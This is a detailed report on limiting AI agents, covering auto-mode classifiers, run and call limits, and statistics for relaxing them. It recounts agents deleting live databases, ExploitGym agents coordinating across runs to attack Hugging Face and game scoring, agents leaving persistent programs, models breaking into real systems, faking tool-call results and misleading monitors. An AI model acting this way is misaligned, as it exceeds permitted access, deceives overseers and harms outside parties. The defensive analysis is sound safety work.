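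In auto mode, most reading and most edits inside the project go ahead without review. A *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, checks almost every other action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls, so neither the agent nor hostile text on a web page can persuade it to approve an action.

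The classifier first runs a quick check, and only actions flagged as suspicious get a slower check with written reasoning. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the slower check reduced wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised the share of missed harmful actions to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

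When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. Developers can't change these thresholds.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would collect 20 blocks in about 5,000 calls, so a very long run can reach the 20-block threshold through false alarms alone. If an agent makes three harmful attempts in a row and the classifier independently misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that it blocks all three is 0.83³, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, at least one harmful action goes through before the pause. Repeated attempts at the same action probably get similar verdicts, so the true figure could differ a good deal. Either way, the pause can't replace limits on the damage that a single action can do.

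Unattended runs have lost part of this protection. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached either threshold, because no user was there to ask. According to Anthropic's November documentation, it still refuses the blocked action but lets the run continue. This change prevents false alarms from ending a long overnight run. It also lets an agent keep attempting harmful actions, so a developer who wants such a run to end has to count the blocks and stop it.

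In auto mode, Claude Code refuses an action if Anthropic's server should review it but returns no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten such failures in a row. Azure SRE Agent, by contrast, once shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of the five safety checks it had been told to run first. The logging service had become unavailable. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Microsoft concluded that the agent should have stopped and asked for help. The company is building a separate check that examines the operation, its target and the evidence for it before an agent acts alone. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires approval for changes and blocks deletions.

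The classifier's default rules cover several of the accidents in earlier sections. They block commands on a shared computing cluster that affect more than the resource the user named, as when Malhotra's cleanup agent deleted other people's jobs. They also block migrations of live databases, which Anthropic's own agents have attempted without permission. If a user tells Claude not to publish any code, the classifier enforces that instruction unless a summary of the conversation has dropped it. Anthropic therefore recommends a *deny rule*, a setting that blocks publishing in every mode.

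Auto mode did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparisons. Testers in one study rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

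Auto mode also lets Claude work nine times as long between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A mistake that the classifier misses can therefore continue for longer before a person can notice it, so limits on run length and call volume matter more.

### Narrowing access during a task

An agent can also become riskier during a run without attempting anything forbidden. The email agent might open a stranger's message that contains instructions addressed to AI systems. Stopping the run would protect the company but might leave 30 harmless emails unlabelled. The company could instead take away the agent's permission to send messages and let it continue labelling.

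Microsoft announced controls of this kind on 19 October 2026 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes three parts. *Dynamic Permissions* gives an agent only the access its task requires, only while the task lasts, and never more than the employee responsible for it has. *Dynamic Agent Risk* continually assesses what the agent is doing, using signals from the company's accounts, data, devices and networks. *Dynamic Conditional Access* can respond to that assessment by making the agent's access read-only or requiring a person's approval. At the highest levels of risk, the company can isolate or stop the agent.

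The product is at an early stage. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (2026) describes a trial of the Dynamic Permissions preview on 17 November by Bradley, a technical architect. The preview could look for excessive permissions and let an administrator forbid one agent from holding two incompatible roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. But it didn't support many types of resource, and it reported that it couldn't check some applications. The preview alone did not demonstrate the full sequence from a rising risk assessment to tighter access during a task.

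Narrowing access can interrupt work just as a hard ceiling can. If the billing agent loses write access immediately after switching the software to pence, it can still check the bills, but it can't undo the switch if they are wrong. The harness or a person needs separate permission to undo it.

The change also has to take effect quickly. According to Microsoft's documentation, one common type of access token, the temporary credential a program presents to a service, lasts about an hour. If the service accepts such a token until it expires, an agent limited to two calls a minute could make about 120 more calls after the company withdraws its access. If each call uses a new credential, as in Azure SRE Agent, the gateway can apply the change to the next call.

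## How limits fail, and how the failure shows

A harness can count every call correctly, stop each run on time and still fail to prevent harm. A single call may be enough to cause harm, or the harmful work may be spread across many runs. A program may keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. People can also weaken a limit by splitting up a job or granting every extension an agent needs.

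### One call can do all the damage

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The call also deleted the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Both articles rely on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

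A limit of n calls caps the total harm at n × d, where d is the most harm that one call can do. At PocketOS, one call could destroy everything, so no limit on calls would have saved the database, and the company needed to reduce the harm that a single call could do.

SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* traces the accident to a mismatched credential in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent then used an access token with much broader permissions. A token that worked only on the test copy would have protected the live database, and backups under a separate credential would have let the company restore it. A cloud provider can also keep deleted data for a day before erasing it, which gives people time to cancel a mistaken deletion. With these precautions, people have more credentials to manage, more storage to pay for, and more work to do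 when an agent has a good reason to delete something.

Instructions were no substitute for an enforced limit. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) notes that the agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune (2025) reported a similar accident in July 2025 with an agent made by the software company Replit. According to Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur who was testing it, the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which set the limit on changes to zero, but the agent could still change the database.

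At PocketOS, a warning sign came before the harmful call. An agent that responds to a failed credential by using one the harness did not issue for the task has already gone beyond what the developer planned for, and the harness can stop the run at that point. A developer can also look for the weakness before any run starts by listing the largest deletion or payment that each credential allows in one call.

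### Separate runs can pool their work

A developer who limits the length of a run usually assumes that each run works alone. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It meant every agent to work in isolation and without internet access, but its containment failed.

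METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

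The agents were trying to get a high score. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the data was obtained, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

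#### How the agents got around their budgets

OpenAI had given the runs different budgets, and many lasted for days. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget found it. The older agent sent the newer one a file of findings so that it could take over the research. METR estimated that the newer agent then handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A limit on the older run could end that agent's part in the project, but the project would continue.

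Budgets also influenced which agents took risks. Coordinating agents looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. Agents close to their limits had less to lose, so the limits made some of them willing to take these risks.

If agents can share notes, a one-hour limit on each agent still allows 700 of them to do 700 hours of work in an hour. Some stages of an attack must happen in order, so 700 agents would not be 700 times as fast as one. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program.

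#### Limits on the whole fleet

A single agent can start a message board, so the risk grows with the number of runs. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one run would do so would be 1% for 100 runs and 86% for 20,000. The real probability is unknown, but METR found that another agent had independently started a smaller board a few hours earlier. Running a test in small batches would reduce the risk, provided that the developer clears shared storage between batches, but the test would take longer.

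The agents needed more than a million entries in a shared service to carry their messages and files. A fleet-wide limit on how much the runs could write there would have restricted the exchange, even if every agent stayed within its own limit. Giving each run its own copy of the service would have been safer still, but more expensive.

An unplanned event suggests that stopping many agents at once can slow an attack without ending it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended the runs. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed little about the scoring. Some of the remaining agents kept going until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

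### Single agents on long runs

Agents can also cause serious harm without working together. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

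The four incidents involved seven runs, each by a single agent. In a later assessment, Anthropic put each run at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and found no sign that the agents had coordinated or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 decided after about 70 actions to publish a malicious software package on a public website, and needed more than 1,300 further actions to do it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the website removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The session timed out at action 1,881, while the model was preparing another package. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before the model published anything. But the developer could not have known that number in advance, and the same limit would have stopped legitimate attempts at difficult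 tasks.

#### A target that stopped before the agent

In another case, the test environment's time limit was shorter than the run's. The environment shut down an internal research model's assigned target after 24 hours, but the run continued, so the model looked for the target elsewhere and broke into unrelated companies' systems. It stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so it was probably luck that it stopped the first time.

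The developer could have prevented this sequence by ending the run when the target shut down. The warning sign would be a series of failed connections to the assigned machine, followed by connections to new ones. Because a brief network fault can look the same at first, the harness should give the agent a few minutes in which it can only retry the original machine.

#### Reminders that wear off

Anthropic also tested whether a reminder would have stopped Mythos 5. It replayed parts of the run and added a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

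A rule stated once at the start of a long run may therefore have little effect by the end. The harness could repeat the rule before every consequential action, but this uses more tokens, and in one in ten replays the model continued even after a fresh reminder. A block on connections to other systems would not depend on the model's attention to the rule.

### Hard tasks need a permitted way to give up

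Many of the agents in these incidents were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators put the impossible share at 30–40%, more than the 22% that no OpenAI model had solved, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring accepted answers obtained by other means.

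The longer a model could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to agents that used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". Agents that solve their task stop early, so those still running after several days are mostly the ones that are stuck. The pattern therefore does not prove that a large budget makes an agent behave worse at any given moment. A shorter limit would help whether or not it does, because it would stop many of the stuck agents before they turned to riskier methods. But it would also hide some of what the models can do, and OpenAI had chosen large budgets to measure their maximum ability.

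Letting a model give up can end a hopeless run without shortening the others. Anthropic tested this on the research model whose target had shut down. It replayed the run with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault had made the task impossible. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to look for alternatives and was considering whether the internet connection was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of attempts.

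The fourth incident appears to fit the same pattern. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident as closely as the others.

An agent that can give up may abandon work it could have finished. Suppose the company with the billing agent gives it 100 repairs, of which 20 are impossible, and a two-hour limit on each. If the agent can't give up, it spends 40 hours on the impossible repairs. If it gives up on each of them after half an hour, it spends ten. If it also wrongly abandons four of the other 80, engineers have to do those four, but saving 30 hours of the agent's time may well justify the extra work.

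The agent may learn to give up whenever a task is difficult. The company can check for this by assigning some hard repairs that it knows are possible. OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Work that continues after the run

Ending a run stops the model from choosing new actions, but it may not stop what the agent has already started. Some of OpenAI's agents left scripts behind that reported to the message board after their own runs had ended. Others put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. A limit on the agent's own calls would not count these checks. The package that Mythos 5 published also ran on other people's computers without further action by the model.

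Later runs can also use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier incident in a shared service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff responded the next day, removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabling 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Stopping individual runs would have left these accounts and storage areas in place.

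To end a run completely, the harness has to shut down the agent's machine, withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel anything the agent scheduled. It also needs a list of accounts, files and programs that the agent created elsewhere, because deleting the machine does not remove them. Removing everything can destroy useful work, such as a test server that an engineer asked a coding agent to leave running. The engineer therefore needs a way to mark the server for keeping, preferably with an expiry date.

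Deleting a channel that agents use to exchange messages does not change what the models have learned. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it rebuilt the service the agents had been using. Tests resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI later discovered that models had learned to improvise such channels during training.

### Jobs split into permitted pieces

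A user can split a forbidden job into parts that each stay within the rules. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did this by giving Claude Code small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Numerical limits can be evaded the same way. If the email agent needs approval for any refund above £20, an employee can avoid the check by asking for five refunds of £20 instead of one of £100.

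Refunds would then cluster just below the limit. If the share between £18 and £20 rises from 3% to 15% after the company introduces the rule, someone should look at who requested them. Some of the increase could be innocent, since employees may have started offering £20 as a standard amount. Several refunds to the same customer within a few days would be stronger evidence of splitting.

The company can respond by limiting each customer's monthly total as well as the size of each refund. This will sometimes delay refunds to a customer with several genuine complaints. Splitting is harder to detect when the pieces are requests for code or information, because they can't simply be added up. The developer has to keep users' requests for longer and examine them together, which reduces privacy and will sometimes cast suspicion on legitimate work. Even then, it will miss a job that a user has divided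 between two companies' models.

### Limits that people raise by habit

A limit that is too tight can protect less than a looser one. Suppose 30 of the billing agent's 100 runs each week reach their one-hour limit, and a reviewer must decide whether each may continue. Most of the runs are going well, so the reviewer soon approves them all after a quick look. The effective limit is now two hours, and the company has lost the careful review that justified stopping runs after one hour.

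The time a reviewer spends on each decision can show whether they are still checking runs carefully, especially if it falls to a few seconds. A high approval rate is weaker evidence, because the runs may deserve approval. The company can also insert an occasional run with a known fault and record whether the reviewer catches it. It should place some of these runs late in the day, because testers in Anthropic's study of manual approvals became less likely to reject a dangerous command after handling many requests.

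If the company raises the limit to two hours and only five runs a week then reach it, the reviewer has six times as long to check each one. But a misunderstanding can also continue for longer before anyone looks. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, doubling the limit raises the number of wrong changes from 10 to 20 a month. This is no worse than the result of a one-hour limit that everyone extends without checking, and the company can at least plan for it.

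If a reviewer lets one run continue for another hour, the next run should start with the original limit. But an engineer who changes the limit setting to finish one urgent repair may forget to change it back. The company can prevent this by making every increase expire unless someone renews it.

### What to watch

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents were so active that a shared service became unavailable. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

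A developer can track the following signs without reading every transcript.

| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs end at the limit | Agents are stuck, or the limit is too tight | The tasks have become harder | Whether the agents were still making progress near the end |
| The same task restarts many times | Someone is using short runs to do a long job | A test repeats each task on purpose | The total time and calls spent on the task |
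| Activity continues after a stop | The agent left a program, schedule or credential behind | An engineer asked for a background job | Who started the activity and whether anyone still needs it |
| Many runs do the same unusual thing | The agents are communicating, or share a mistake | A common instruction or software update | What the runs had read or received beforehand |

Each sign has to be compared with its normal level. If 5% of runs usually reach the limit, a week with 200 runs should produce about ten that do, with a standard deviation of about three. Twenty would be unusual enough to investigate. Much smaller counts can be informative when several runs take the same unusual action. If each of 100 independent runs has a 1% chance of contacting a particular outside address, the chance that five or more do so is about 0.3%.

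Agents can behave alike without communicating. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company because its name matched the fictional target's. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were communicating, and after one of them found a way in, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In both cases, counting the runs that were contacting the same outside organisation could have revealed a problem.

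Developers should take such counts from the services the agents use, because an agent's own record may be wrong. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. If METR is right, a simple count of calls could still be accurate, but a budget that weights calls by severity could count a harmless action when the agent had performed a harmful one.

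An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its new monitors that review transcripts after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A count of connections to unfamiliar systems would not depend on the model's explanation.

Someone also has to act on the signs. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In that time, an agent limited to two calls a minute could make about 23,000 calls. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the same agent could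 make about 120 calls before the pause. This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so OpenAI is also building tools that can stop only the runs involving a particular type of agent or task.

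## How much evidence justifies raising a limit

A company whose agent has worked for months without a serious failure will want to let it run longer or run more copies of it. The diagram by Shevlane and colleagues shows a model's exposure growing with the evidence for its safety, but it gives no amounts. Simple statistics can supply some, provided the runs after a limit is raised resemble the runs before.

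### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent has completed n independent runs without a serious failure. If its failure rate were p, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). At p = 3/n, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%.

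If the next stage allows 30,000 runs, a failure rate of 0.1% means 30 serious failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 runs without a serious failure can't rule out a rate of 0.1%.

Another formula gives the chance that the next stage will also be clean. Suppose that before the first run, the company considers every failure rate p from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. This simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m = n. The table applies both calculations to a record of 3,000 clean runs.

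| Runs in the next stage | Failures the 95% bound permits | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 95% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 9% |

For rare disasters, the amount of evidence needed quickly becomes impractical. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. At the time, the self-driving company Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles.

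A record is also weaker evidence if the company's checks miss some failures. If they find only a share d of serious failures, the bound rises to 3/(dn). With 3,000 runs and checks that find half the failures, it is 0.2%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found its fourth break-in late because its first search had missed a set of test runs with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious. Checks that work on one model may also find fewer failures in the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

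Runs that share a cause of failure also provide less evidence. Suppose the email agent completes 100 runs a day for 30 days, and the most likely failure is misreading that day's policy update, which would affect every run that day. The company then has 30 independent tests of the agent's reading, not 3,000, and can only put an upper bound of 10% on the chance of a misreading on any given day.

### Expanding in steps

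A uniform prior over the failure rate is too pessimistic for most systems that companies release, because it treats a rate above 50% as just as likely as one below 50%. Nobody would deploy an agent on that belief. But a more optimistic prior has to be based on evidence other than the deployment record, such as the system's design and testing.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from an assessor's estimate, made before operation begins, of the probability that the system will never cause the accident in question. The method makes worst-case assumptions about everything else. It gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that the record supports at a chosen level of confidence. The table applies the paper's results to an agent with 3,000 clean runs.

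| Runs in the next stage | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no failures | Prior confidence needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7% | 53% |
| 600 | 50% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 96% |
| 15,000 | 92% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 93% | 99% |

In the row for 3,000 further runs, the worst case is a flawed agent that fails about once in 4,000 runs. Such an agent has a 48% chance of completing the first 3,000 runs without a failure, and a 52% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000. An assessor who was 82% sure at the start that the agent had no flaw would put the chance of a flaw at 9.4% after 3,000 runs without a failure. The chance of a failure in the next 3,000 runs is then 52% of 9.4%, or just under 5%.

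The last row shows how little a record can add to confidence in a large expansion. An assessor needs 93% confidence before the first run to have 95% confidence about the next 30,000, so 3,000 clean runs add only two percentage points. The record adds much more to confidence in a small expansion.

The formal case for relaxing an AI model's limits gradually resembles the argument about aircraft software in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). The Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million times, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation by a small fleet. If those months go well, the longer record supports another six months with more aircraft.

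A growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon quickly. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, five self-driving vehicles operate safely for two years, which supports 600 further vehicle-months. Those would last ten years if the fleet stayed at five vehicles, but ten months if the manufacturer added ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months. A company can add AI agents much faster than a factory can build cars. If it goes from five copies of an agent to 100, it uses up the supported runs 20 times as fast.

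#### What the method assumes

The calculation treats each run as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, before and after the expansion. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. Similarly, an email agent's record from quiet months is weak evidence of how safely it will act in the week after a product recall. Under this method, a single accident also eliminates all confidence in the system, which makes sense only if a safe system should have no accidents during the period.

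The assessor also needs a substantial prior probability that the system will never fail. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled environments, but not for a whole self-driving system on public roads. Similarly, a company could be 82% sure that a short program in the payment service will never fail to reject a refund above £20, but it could hardly be that sure that a language model will never misread a refund policy. Confidence in a very low failure rate can be enough instead, but only if the next stage is so short that the remaining risk is negligible.

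Finally, the system must not change. Bishop and colleagues allow an old record to count for a new version if the developer can show that the change did not reduce safety, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods based on similar assumptions. A developer can't assume that a new AI model is at least as safe as the old one. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

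### What short runs can't show

Raising a rate limit or a fleet limit can give the company more runs of the kind it has already observed, whereas raising a run-length limit produces a new kind. If the harness stops every run after an hour, 10,000 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate in the first hour, but they contain no information about the second. Statisticians call such data *censored*, because observation stops before a later failure could occur.

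The company might infer a failure rate of at most 0.03% per hour from 10,000 one-hour runs without a failure. Extending this to at most 0.24% for an eight-hour run assumes that the rate stays constant during a run, which Zhao's experiments with chains of calculations give reason to doubt. Also, an attack that takes two hours could not have finished in any of the one-hour runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated hacking exercises for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Some results were censored because the exercises ended early. In 153 of 200 exercises, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 filled its context window before reaching the turn limit. It created a fake identity in 27% of the exercises but used one to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. For other models, the two rates were closer. The researchers think Opus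 4.8 might have done more harm in longer exercises.

#### Letting a few runs continue

A developer can gather evidence about longer runs by letting a small share of runs continue past the current limit under close observation. Suppose the current limit is L and the proposed one is 2L. To bound the chance of a serious failure between L and 2L at u, the developer needs 3/u runs of the full length 2L without a serious failure. If N runs a week reach the current limit and the developer extends a share s of them, collecting these runs takes 3/(usN) weeks, provided the extended runs use their full time.

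The share s determines how long the trial takes, but not how many extended runs it needs. If the true failure rate is q, the developer should expect 3q/u failures during the trial, whatever the share. A small share helps because few extended runs are active at once, so people can watch each one and stop it quickly.

Suppose 30 of the billing agent's runs reach the one-hour limit each week, and the company extends ten of them to two hours. After 30 weeks without a serious failure, it has 300 extended runs and can put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of serious failure in the second hour, because a true rate of 1% would have produced at least one failure with 95% probability. If a bound of 5% were enough, the company would need only 60 extended runs, which would take six weeks.

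The company should choose the ten runs at random from those that reach the limit. If reviewers extended only the most promising runs, their clean record would come from the easiest work. Runs that end earlier, such as a 20-minute repair, provide no evidence about the second hour.

Now suppose the company lets 60 of the extended runs continue for a third hour. After 10,000 ordinary runs, it would have the following evidence.

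| Hour of the run | Clean runs that lasted through it | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Second | 300 | 1% |
| Third | 60 | 5% |
| Fourth | 0 | No useful bound |

Adding the bounds gives about 6% for a three-hour run, nearly all of it from the third hour. Another 10,000 one-hour runs would lower this total by less than 0.02 percentage points, while 60 more observations of the third hour would lower it by 2.5 points.

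The trial may still not justify the higher limit. If all 30 runs a week get a second hour, that is about 1,560 second hours a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean about 16 serious failures. The company might accept 16 faulty changes that an engineer can repair, but not 16 losses of the billing database.

### How aviation raised a limit on duration

Regulators have raised a limit on flights by twin-engine airliners in a similar way. If one engine fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so the rules limit how many minutes away the nearest suitable airport may be. The limit in the United States was once 60 minutes. It rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia. The Boeing 777 later received selective approval for 207 minutes, according to Defense Daily.

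In *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned its earlier guidance into uniform regulations. A manufacturer can qualify through service experience, which normally requires 250,000 engine-hours across all airlines for the combination of airplane and engine. The thresholds are based on how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those thresholds, using 240 minutes for the last row.

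| Approved time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Chance that the second engine also fails on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 1 in 25,000 |

At 120 minutes, a manufacturer with a rate above 0.02 must also list corrective actions that would lower it to 0.02. The required reliability rises faster than the permitted time, so the risk during each diversion falls as the limit increases.

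The FAA bases these decisions on single-engine shutdowns, which aircraft usually survive, so it doesn't have to wait for crashes. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours allow a reasonable estimate of the shutdown rate, while an absence of crashes over the same period would be weak evidence about disasters that happen once in many millions of hours. A company could likewise count an agent's blocked actions, or its attempts to use credentials that the harness did not issue. An engineer can calculate roughly how often a second engine will fail during a diversion, but nobody has established a comparable relationship between an agent's minor violations and its serious ones.

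The last column assumes that the two engines fail independently, but a fuel problem could stop both, so the rules also set requirements for the fuel system. Copies of an agent are even less independent than two engines.

The FAA's rules also avoid the problem of censoring. One method allows approval before long service experience, but the manufacturer has to fly tests of the maximum duration, with diversions of the maximum length on one engine. Another method requires only 15,000 engine-hours of service, 6% of the usual amount, if the manufacturer also meets most of the early-approval requirements and passes a flight test. A developer could similarly accept a shorter record for an agent that has passed long tests and is designed to limit the damage it can do.

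Service experience from other aircraft can reduce the required hours, but a significant part of the record has to come from the new combination itself. A company that changes the model inside an agent could apply the same rule by repeating part of the trial. FAA documents also list criteria for 138 minutes (issued in 1994) and 207 minutes (issued in 2000), which are 15% above the 120- and 180-minute limits. The shutdown rate also has to stay low after approval.

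An AI model's behaviour can depend on the situation it appears to be in, whereas an engine runs the same way whether or not anyone is recording its shutdowns. This is the main reason to doubt that a model's clean record will last when a limit is raised.

### When the limit itself explains the good behaviour

An agent may behave well because it is limited, watched or tested. If so, a clean record under those conditions doesn't show how the agent will behave when the developer relaxes them.

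The simplest version of this objection is that a model may have a clean record only because it had no opportunity to misbehave. An email agent that can't issue refunds will have a perfect record on refunds. The version about watching and testing assumes that the model can recognise when people are judging its behaviour, that it behaves better when it recognises this, and that conditions after the increase will look different to it. The study by Järviniemi and colleagues provides evidence on most of these points.

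#### The UK institute's replay study

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

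In the institute's analysis, published in October, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Another program simulated the results of every tool call, so the replays could not affect anyone. The researchers also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of the model's earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these replays, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

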